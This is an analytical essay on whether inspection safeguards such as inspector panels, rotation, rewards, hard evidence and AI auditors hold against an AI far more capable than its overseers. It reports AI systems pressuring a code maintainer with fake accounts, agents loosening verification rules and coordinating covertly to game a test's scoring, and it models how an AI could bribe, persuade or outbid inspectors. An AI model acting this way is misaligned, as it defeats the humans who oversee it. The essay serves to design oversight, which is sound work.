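Half of all banks are good to begin with, so a regulator who hides that they can't follow complicated arguments learns almost nothing from the banks' arguments. A regulator who admits it and insists on a simple argument does as well as an expert, because a bad bank finds a simple argument just as hard to produce as a complicated one. But this result assumes that a good bank can find a simple argument as easily as a complicated one. A new type of reactor, for example, might be safe and still have no simple defence.

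The history of bank regulation fits this model, but it also fits others. Martin Hellwig, the economist who coined the phrase "regulatory capture by sophistication", thought regulators were so impressed by the banks' techniques that they lost sight of the conflict between bank managers' interests and the public's.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives more weight to who makes the argument. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. He told ProMarket that before the crisis many officials in Washington were "kind of blown away" by rich and clever people from Wall Street. He also thinks officials are more likely to accept an industry's claims when the subject is very technical.

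There is some evidence of such deference. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to examine how it supervised banks. A number of people believed that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and had therefore pursued problems less forcefully. In 2003, another federal regulator proposed to exempt national banks from many state laws. Kwak reports that it received more than 2,700 letters and kept the central part of the plan, even though most of the letters that were not form letters opposed it.

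Kwak admits that such cases do not prove capture. The regulators had plausible arguments for lighter rules, and a bad outcome does not show that a decision was unreasonable at the time. He also describes what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". American agencies have to consider everything outsiders submit, so an interest group can overwhelm them with complicated material. Producing it used to require a large staff of lawyers and analysts, but an AI system can do so almost instantly.

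### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings than an unrelated chat did.

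| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by about four points.

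The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and groups of persuaders who made more claims were generally more persuasive. The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and did as well as the slowed-down AI.

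False claims worked about as well as true ones, which matters more for inspection. Listeners who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Knowing more about the topic gave only limited protection. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 among better informed ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The effects on political attitudes had also faded after five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for humans.

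The listeners were members of the public taking online surveys, not trained inspectors. They gave opinions on policy and lost nothing if they believed something false. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

### Does it work outside the laboratory?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these results do not carry over to the real world. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. When one campaign had a chatbot text voters, only 1.7 percent replied, and at most a fifth of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour. Tadepalli concludes that persuasion is easy in experiments because the participants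 have already agreed to listen.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates AI as more persuasive overall than an ordinary person but less persuasive than a typical professional. Linch accepts that AI beats experts in experiments but gives more weight to its seemingly small effect outside them. Linch also thinks Hackenburg and colleagues overstate the donation result, since nobody could give more than £1.

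The election results are weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations. The chatbot's low reply rate is more informative, but it mainly shows how hard it is to get a voter's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks attention is hard to get, and that changing a view people already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

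Inspectors have to read what the inspected party sends them, so the difficulty of getting attention does little to protect them. They are better compared to people who want to hear the arguments. Linch describes a study in which researchers from Zurich secretly let an AI post on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI's accounts were more persuasive than about 98 percent of users. The AI also lied freely, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor.

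There are better reasons to expect smaller effects on inspectors: they know their subject, can demand proof, and may have to defend their report to a superior. The effect fades with time, but this helps only if they can wait before deciding, and an inspector may sign the report the same day. Even a moderate effect could matter in a borderline case. Among listeners who at first opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans.

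### What each remedy costs when the inspected party is right

The experiments suggest limiting how much an AI may write and how fast. An AI under such limits would still be persuasive, since the slowed-down AI matched coached debaters, who moved their listeners by 9.7 points. The limit would also have to cover the whole exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed each side at most ten messages, but without such a cap an AI could spread the same 37 claims over more messages.

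A better limit might depend on how much the inspector can check. If each claim takes 15 minutes to verify, 12 claims take three hours and 37 take more than nine. But a limit of 12 would let a dishonest company choose the claims that made it look best, and an honest company whose safety case rests on 37 facts would have to leave out 25 of them, which might lead the inspector to reject a safe plant.

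Fixed decision rules leave less room for argument. Hakenes and Schnabel recommend simpler regulation, or at least a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that applies whatever the bank's risk model shows. They acknowledge that such a ratio doesn't account for risk, so a very safe bank has to hold as much capital as a risky one of the same size. They also suggest paying regulators enough to attract people who can follow the banks' arguments. This avoids treating safe and risky banks alike, but most countries would have to raise regulators' pay sharply.

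Setting a rule before the principal sees the results also prevents a company from explaining them away afterwards. The investor in the earlier example could have decided in advance to count all five start-ups. But if something really changed after the second failure, the investor would use a forecast of 57 percent when the right one was 80 percent, and might turn down a good investment.

A stricter standard of proof has a similar drawback when tests are imperfect. Suppose the best available test passes all 30 compliant plants and 14 of the 70 noncompliant ones. Only 68 percent of the plants that pass are compliant, so an inspector who requires an 80 percent chance of compliance has to reject all 44, including the 30 compliant ones.

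It may be unwise for the principal to go further and forbid the company to argue with the inspector at all. In the model in Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, some of an industry's efforts to win over a regulator also produce information that leads to better policy. The industry has less reason to produce that information if the regulator is immune to influence.

Another remedy is to let someone argue the opposite case. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied parties who can hide evidence but cannot forge it. A sufficiently sceptical decision-maker needs to hear from only one such party, because they can assume the worst about anything it fails to prove. A less sophisticated decision-maker can still reach the right decision if the parties have opposing interests, since one party has a reason to reveal what another hides.

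In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole explained why it may be better to give the two sides of a case to different people. Suppose an investigator earns a reward only if the evidence changes the principal's decision. An investigator who has found a fact in favour of approval has no reason to look for one against approval, because the two would cancel out and the reward would be lost. If each side has its own investigator, both have a reason to keep looking.

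This works best with evidence that the inspector can check. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that facts tend to lose their influence when the two sides offer competing explanations of them. A critic of the entrepreneur could say that special circumstances had made each of the five results inevitable. This explanation fits the record perfectly but doesn't help predict how the next start-up will do, so the investor would return to the 50 percent they would have guessed without any record. An inspector who initially thinks a plant is 30 percent likely to comply would likewise return to that estimate and reject the plant, even if the record, properly understood, showed that it was safe.

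The opponent also has to match the number of claims the other side makes. Even after coaching, the debaters made about five checkable claims in a conversation, while the AI made 37. A second AI could match the first as long as it did not side with it. It might help more than a second human inspector, whom the same argument could also persuade. But an inspector who cannot follow the company's argument may not be able to follow the reply either.

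Industries sometimes have natural opponents. Kwak notes that telecommunications companies fought technology companies over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, but almost nobody with influence opposed the expansion of mortgage lending before 2008. Where an industry has no such opponent, an agency can appoint a devil's advocate from its own staff, a safeguard listed in the volume Carpenter and Moss edited. The advocate has to object to safe plants as well as dangerous ones, so the owner of a safe plant will wait longer and spend more on answering objections, and may still lose if the advocate is the better debater.

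## Which safeguards hold against an AI far more capable than its inspectors?

No experiment has tested human inspectors against an AI far more capable than they are. The closest evidence comes from studies of bribery between people, AI systems that persuade members of the public, and AI agents of similar ability that check one another's work. Going further means applying models of human inspectors to a case they were not designed for. Calculations with invented numbers can show what each safeguard depends on, but not how well it would work.

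AI systems have already pressured people who check their work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that a model had submitted malicious code to a software project during a security test in July, and had created fake accounts to push the maintainer into accepting it. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the maintainer noticed and refused. The maintainer had much the same role as an inspector, and in this case one alert person was enough to block the code. A more capable system might create more convincing fake accounts.

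### Rewards that the AI can outbid

In the two-inspector game, an inspector who exposes a lying colleague earns a reward, so the firm has to offer each inspector more than that reward. Now suppose the inspected party is an AI with much more at stake than the firm. A false report is worth 1,000,000 to the AI, and the principal can pay at most 100 to an inspector who exposes it. The AI can offer two inspectors 101 each and keep almost all of its gain. Bribing n inspectors costs a little over 100 × n, so the AI can afford to bribe all of them until there are about 10,000. If each inspector costs 20 to employ, as in the earlier example, the principal would have to spend 200,000 to employ that many for a single report.

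A larger reward would reduce the number of inspectors needed. If the principal could pay 10,000, about 100 inspectors would be enough, and the principal would rarely have to pay. But the reward cannot exceed what the principal owns, and an AI that escaped human control might gain more than that.

Heavy penalties for lying do not solve the problem, because the AI could tell each inspector, truthfully or not, that all the others had agreed to lie and nobody would expose the lie.

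The figure of 10,000 assumes that every inspector can be bought. Suppose instead that one inspector in a hundred would refuse any sum and hand over the evidence. The AI could then buy a whole panel of 100 only 37 percent of the time, and a panel of 500 less than 1 percent of the time. Relying on scruples therefore takes far fewer inspectors than relying on rewards, as long as the AI cannot identify those who would refuse and keep them off the panel.

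### Would an inspector believe the AI?

An inspector who hides evidence in return for a later payment cannot go to court if the AI does not pay. In the rotation example, the factory kept its promises only because it expected to need the same inspector again. If one false report frees the AI from all further inspection, the AI has no such reason to pay, so a rational inspector should treat its promise as worthless.

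Approvals that expire every month limit the damage from one bad report, but they also give the AI a reason to keep its promises to inspectors, because it will need them again. The principal can send different inspectors each month, but this does not help if the new ones can see how the AI treated their predecessors, as the regulators in De Chiara and Schwarz's model can.

Inspectors may also be less careful than the theory assumes. An AI that doesn't intend to pay can promise any amount to any number of people, so the limit of 10,000 inspectors no longer applies. An inspector who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving 1,000,000 values the promise at 1,000, which is ten times the reward for honesty. The inspector should trust larger offers less, because a larger debt gives the AI more reason to default.

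It may not even be clear who owes the money. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that developers can copy, modify or restart an AI at almost no cost. They see this as a problem for sanctions, since a developer could slightly change a penalised model and release it under a new name. It also weakens promises, because the version that made the promise may no longer be running when the payment is due. But a later version might pay to protect a shared reputation. An AI with a long public record of keeping its word would be easier to believe, so the reliability that developers have good reason to want could make a secret offer more tempting.

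The problem of trust largely disappears if the AI can pay the inspector at once. They could exchange money for evidence piece by piece, so that neither ever had much to lose. An AI could not do this without access to money or to someone who would pay on its behalf. Cutting off that access is therefore itself a safeguard, although it makes the AI less useful for work that involves spending.

The AI's best bribe may be knowledge rather than money. Suppose it knows how to treat an illness that is killing the inspector's child. Explaining the treatment costs the AI 10, and the inspector would pay 500,000 for it. A human bribe usually loses value in transfer, but this one is worth far more to the inspector than it costs the AI. To prevent the deal, the principal would have to pay the inspector 500,000. Laffont and Tirole thought it unlikely in developed economies that outsiders could reward an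 agency more cheaply than the government can, but this could become normal with an AI that has valuable knowledge.

The principal could make such offers worthless by having the AI publish the treatment, because nobody would then need to bargain for it. This works only if the principal knows what to ask for and the AI complies.

The AI could also offer the treatment to everyone if the inspector approves its release. This might tempt even the one inspector in a hundred who refuses all bribes, since accepting would bring no personal gain and might save many lives. Because such an offer is closer to an argument than to a bribe, the inspector's scruples no longer protect against it.

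### One argument that works on everyone

Suppose the AI persuades each inspector with probability 0.9, and any one unconvinced inspector can block the approval. If the inspectors decide independently, the AI persuades all ten members of a panel 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰) and all fifty members of a larger panel 0.5 percent of the time. The principal can therefore make even a very persuasive AI fail by adding inspectors.

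Now suppose that half the time the AI finds one argument that persuades every inspector. To keep each inspector's overall chance of being persuaded at 0.9, the AI must persuade each of them with probability 0.8 the rest of the time. It then wins over all ten inspectors 55 percent of the time and all fifty 50 percent of the time. If γ is the chance of a universal argument and q is the chance of persuading each inspector without one, the AI wins over all n inspectors with probability γ + (1 − γ) × qⁿ. Adding inspectors reduces the second term towards zero but does not change γ.

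| How often one argument works on everyone | AI persuades all of 10 inspectors | AI persuades all of 50 inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the time | 35% | 1.5% |
| 10% of the time | 38% | 10% |
| Half the time | 55% | 50% |

A principal who tried this with ten inspectors could hardly tell the first three rows apart, but with fifty inspectors the risk in the third row is about twenty times that in the first. Nobody has measured γ for trained inspectors. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters recorded average changes of opinion, so we can't tell from them whether the same argument would win over a whole panel.

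The calculation also depends on each inspector having a veto. If a majority decided, the AI would win over at least six of ten independent inspectors 99.8 percent of the time, so the panel would do worse than a single inspector. But giving every inspector a veto would block many safe systems. If each inspector wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, a panel of ten blocks 40 percent and a panel of fifty blocks 92 percent. The principal could accept only objections backed by evidence it can check. This would remove many mistaken vetoes, but also every sound objection that an inspector could not prove.

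Redundancy also fails if the AI can keep trying. A second, independent attempt on everyone who refused would raise its chance of persuading each inspector from 0.9 to 0.99. It would then persuade all ten 90 percent of the time and all fifty 61 percent of the time. Allowing only one submission per system would prevent this, but it would penalize an honest developer who left something out. It also wouldn't stop the AI from testing its arguments on other people, or on models of people, before it submits anything.

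To reduce γ, the principal has to give inspectors different information and keep them apart. Some might read only the raw test results, without the AI's explanation. They would miss some innocent explanations of bad results, but the AI could not use its explanation to persuade them. Inspectors who consult outsiders online would need to know that those outsiders are real people, because in the July incident one system used fake accounts to try to look like several independent people.

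### AI systems as fellow inspectors

An inspector who cannot follow a very capable AI might ask another AI for help. The second AI can read as fast as the first and understand more of what it says than the inspector can, but it may also share the first AI's weaknesses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) analyses this risk with the same formula as in the persuasion example. The formula comes from reliability engineering, where it describes backup components that fail for the same reason.

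In their example, an agent that checks invoices reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions. Instructions that deceive the agent will tend to deceive an auditor built on the same model too. The table applies their assumptions to 1,000 faults, of which the inspected AI misses 100.

| What the auditor shares with the inspected AI | Missed faults that one auditor catches | Missed faults that escape any number of such auditors |
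|---|---|---|
| Same model family, tools and safeguards | 10 | 90 |
| Different model version, but some of the same tools or safeguards | 29 | 70 |
| Different model family, developer and tools | 51 | 46 |
| Several developers' models plus a fixed checking program | 86 | 5 |

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose most of these values themselves and measured none of them on real audits. The third row has the best support, from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' mistakes, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For nine judges to be equivalent to two, ρ must be about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3.

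The last column gives upper limits. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the same correlation could arise if some faults are harder to find than others but none is certain to be missed by everyone. In that case, nine reviewers would all miss about 0.9 percent of faults, instead of 4.6 percent. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to study how often three or more auditors miss the same fault, not just two. The difference matters more with a hostile AI, which could search for the faults that all its auditors miss.

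The fixed checking program in the last row is ordinary software that applies written rules. The AI cannot persuade it, and anyone can run it again. It can still fail if it reads incomplete records or if its author wrote the wrong rule, and it does not detect problems its author did not think of.

AI inspectors can also become lenient without any bribe or clever argument. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI agents that each completed a task and then checked the other's work, over ten rounds. The rules allowed an agent to accept the work only after reading a complete log of how the other had done it. The logs were too long to send, so an obedient agent had to reject everything. But 87 percent of the work was correct, and the feedback after each round marked rejecting correct work as a mistake. The agents wrote themselves notes that relaxed the rule, and soon each approved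 the other's work unseen.

The more competent the inspected party, the stronger the inspector's incentive to be lenient. Suppose an agent gains 1 for a correct verdict, loses 1 for rejecting good work, and loses 1 + λ for accepting bad work. If the work is good with probability p, blind acceptance scores better than blind rejection unless λ is at least (4p − 2) / (1 − p). Luo and colleagues put this threshold at about 11 for their agents. By the same formula, it would be 196 if the work were good 99 percent of the time, and nearly 2,000 at 99.9 percent. A human inspector whose employer judged every verdict by its outcome would face the same incentive. If an AI behaved well until the one occasion that mattered, every earlier objection from its inspectors would look mistaken.

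Luo and colleagues' remedy was to reward evidence instead of results. During training, an agent lost a point for accepting work without the log, even if the work was good, and lost nothing for rejecting it. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unseen work fell from 65 percent to 1 percent, and the agents completed their own tasks about as well as before. The method needs evidence that a simple program can recognise. Here the program only had to check that the whole log had arrived, not decide whether a much more capable system had hidden something in it.

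Rotation works differently for AI inspectors than for people, since a principal can wipe an AI's memory. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents in a similar game develop a habit of approving each other's unseen work, then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. While the game kept rewarding approval, the habit returned within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer was a different model. When the rewards stopped, the newcomers followed the rule, but the remaining agents still approved between 56 and 99 percent of unseen work, depending on the model.

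Two measures worked much better. Wiping both agents' memories after the rewards had stopped ended the habit in every case. When the agents could exchange complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, even without a wipe. A penalty for breaking the rule had no significant effect unless a message explained it, and even then it worked well on only one of three models. Cahyono's agents were of similar ability and neither tried to deceive the other, so the results are better evidence about careless inspectors than about captured ones.

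Wiping an inspector's memory erases what it has learned about the system it inspects. Identical copies of one inspector are a poor substitute for a panel of different inspectors, because an argument that wins over one copy will probably win over the rest. If the inspected AI can obtain a copy, it can practise its arguments on that copy.

AI inspectors that are supposed to work separately may also find ways to communicate. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during a security test turned a software repository into a shared message board. They used it to coordinate a break-in at another company, apparently to make the test's scoring system pass tasks that could not be solved. The two-inspector game requires keeping inspectors apart, which may therefore be harder with AI systems than with people.

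### What the other safeguards still achieve

Rotating inspectors is meant to prevent corruption that takes time to develop, but a persuasive AI may need only one conversation. Rotation can still help if approvals expire, because each renewal gives the principal another chance to catch a mistake. If a new inspector has to renew an AI's approval every month, and the AI persuades each one independently with probability 0.9, it keeps its approval for a whole year only 28 percent of the time. That rises to 53 percent if half the time the AI has an argument that persuades every inspector, and otherwise it persuades each one with probability 0.8, which leaves the overall chance per inspector at 0.9. The principal must also be able to withdraw the AI after a refusal, since otherwise only the first inspector's decision matters. One drawback of rotation is that new inspectors know less than the people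 they replace, while the AI can remember every inspector it has met.

Secret differences in inspectors' pay stop working when the stake is very large, because an AI with 1,000,000 to gain can offer every inspector the highest price. Stapenhurst and Clausen's secret lottery needs a prize slightly larger than the stake, so a principal who can pay at most 100 cannot fund it.

Keeping the inspectors' identities secret is more useful, because an AI cannot bribe people it cannot find or tailor an argument to someone it knows nothing about. If the inspectors publish only a verdict, the AI also cannot learn which arguments came close to working. However, secret inspectors cannot question the AI directly, and the public cannot check them for conflicts of interest. An AI that expects hidden inspectors may also put its arguments into the records they will read.

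An inspector can use hard evidence without being able to match the AI in debate. The value of such evidence is clearest when compared with asking the system about itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulations. The model often went ahead with the attack even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An inspector who relied on its answers to direct questions would have expected better conduct.

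Evidence is hard only if the AI cannot alter it. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank records by who could have tampered with them. The AI's own account is the weakest, followed by logs that its developer controls. Logs are stronger when an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint of them, since any later change would show. The strongest records come from secure hardware that certifies which program produced them, although this doesn't prove that the program behaved well.

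A genuine record can still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored public web addresses and found 298 pages that had changed between visits. In 294 of these cases, the page was the same length as before, so checking its length would have missed the change. Like any strict standard of proof, requiring hard evidence also means rejecting some safe systems.

A bribed or persuaded inspector could still hide hard evidence. The principal can prevent this by sending test records straight to several places at once, so that no single person can suppress them. This removes the inspector as a target for bribes, but the principal must then interpret the records, and the AI may try to persuade the principal instead.

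Smaller stakes make every other safeguard easier. Suppose the principal replaces one decision worth 1,000,000 to the AI with a thousand decisions worth 1,000 each. With a reward of 100, eleven inspectors are enough for each decision. That makes 11,000 inspections in total, so the principal saves no work, but one panel's failure means a loss of 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. Splitting the decision causes delay, and if the AI's useful work grows with its freedom, each approval also allows only a thousandth of the benefit.

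This works only if the stakes really are separate. A permission that looks minor might let the AI copy itself to computers outside the principal's control, which would make the permission worth the whole 1,000,000. The principal would then have sent eleven inspectors when it needed 10,000, because it did not know what the AI could do with the permission.

### Do models made for people apply?

Economists' models of hidden information usually leave out this kind of ignorance, which is one reason for a long dispute about whether the models apply to advanced AI. The dispute began when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a future in which machine learning becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Companies would deliver profits partly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Some systems would seek influence for its own sake and learn to satisfy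 whatever standard people used to check them, until people lost control.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit the large literature on principals and agents, which has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most models in that literature assume perfectly rational agents yet predict only modest rents and losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with abler advisers. He therefore thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe AI is different.

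Christiano denied that his account required unusually large rents. He thought AI systems might earn ordinary rents while people became richer too. The danger would come later, if the systems had gained enough influence to win a conflict. Agency models measure what an agent gains from a job but mostly leave out how it uses those gains afterwards. That use bears directly on inspection, because an AI could spend what it keeps from one job on bribing inspectors later.

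The assumption of perfect rationality supports Hanson less than it first appears to, because the models usually make the principal perfectly rational too. Very few include the gap in reasoning power between principal and agent that causes the concern. Most also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. A model could include a harmful action that the principal has overlooked, but the harm would then follow from that assumption, and the model would provide no evidence of how likely such an oversight is.

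Hanson's claim also depends on the qualifier "all else equal." Hanson lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including agents whose knowledge and actions are hard to see, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. A very capable AI could well bring about all three.

Another assumption is that courts will enforce the principal's contracts. Tirole's owner can always withhold the manager's wage, but a principal may have no way to punish an AI that has escaped its control. One reply is that people would stop using AI systems they could no longer hold to any terms, but this is convincing only if they noticed in time and were still able to stop.

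Other writers are more confident that existing theory will help. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, regards principal-agent economics and the law of agency as a robust framework for many of the problems AI agents raise. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economic framework also fits AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, because it deals with hidden information and conflicting aims. It adds that some terms AI researchers have recently coined describe behaviour economists had already defined. Both works start from agents built on language models, and a framework that suits those agents could still fail when the gap in ability between an AI and its inspectors becomes extreme.

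*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can delegate decisions to a central bank because it can judge the results, question the bank's officials and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, all of them weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the AI does. The AI might even end up monitoring its overseers, since it would understand them much better than they understood it.

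Rost's argument concerns an AI that holds public authority. Extending it to an AI under inspection seems reasonable for monitoring, which both cases need. Suppose a principal relies on three safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one case in a thousand. If they all depend on the same people understanding the same explanation, they may fail together in one case in ten.

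One objection is that Rost builds the conclusion into the test by judging a system beyond human understanding against standards that require people to understand it. Rost replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks do well on accountability, while the use of secret algorithms in criminal sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This answers the charge that nothing could pass. But Rost calls the gap between the AI and its overseers "radical" once they can no longer evaluate it well enough for these checks to work, so the checks' failure there is to be expected.

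How soon an AI reaches that point depends on the task. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that nobody could follow even with full access to it. Neither kind matters much if people can check the result without the reasoning. For example, a simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however capable the AI that wrote it. But an inspector who has to approve a plan for running a power grid has no program that can determine whether the plan will still be safe in ten years, and so will depend on the AI's explanation. Rost therefore suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results.
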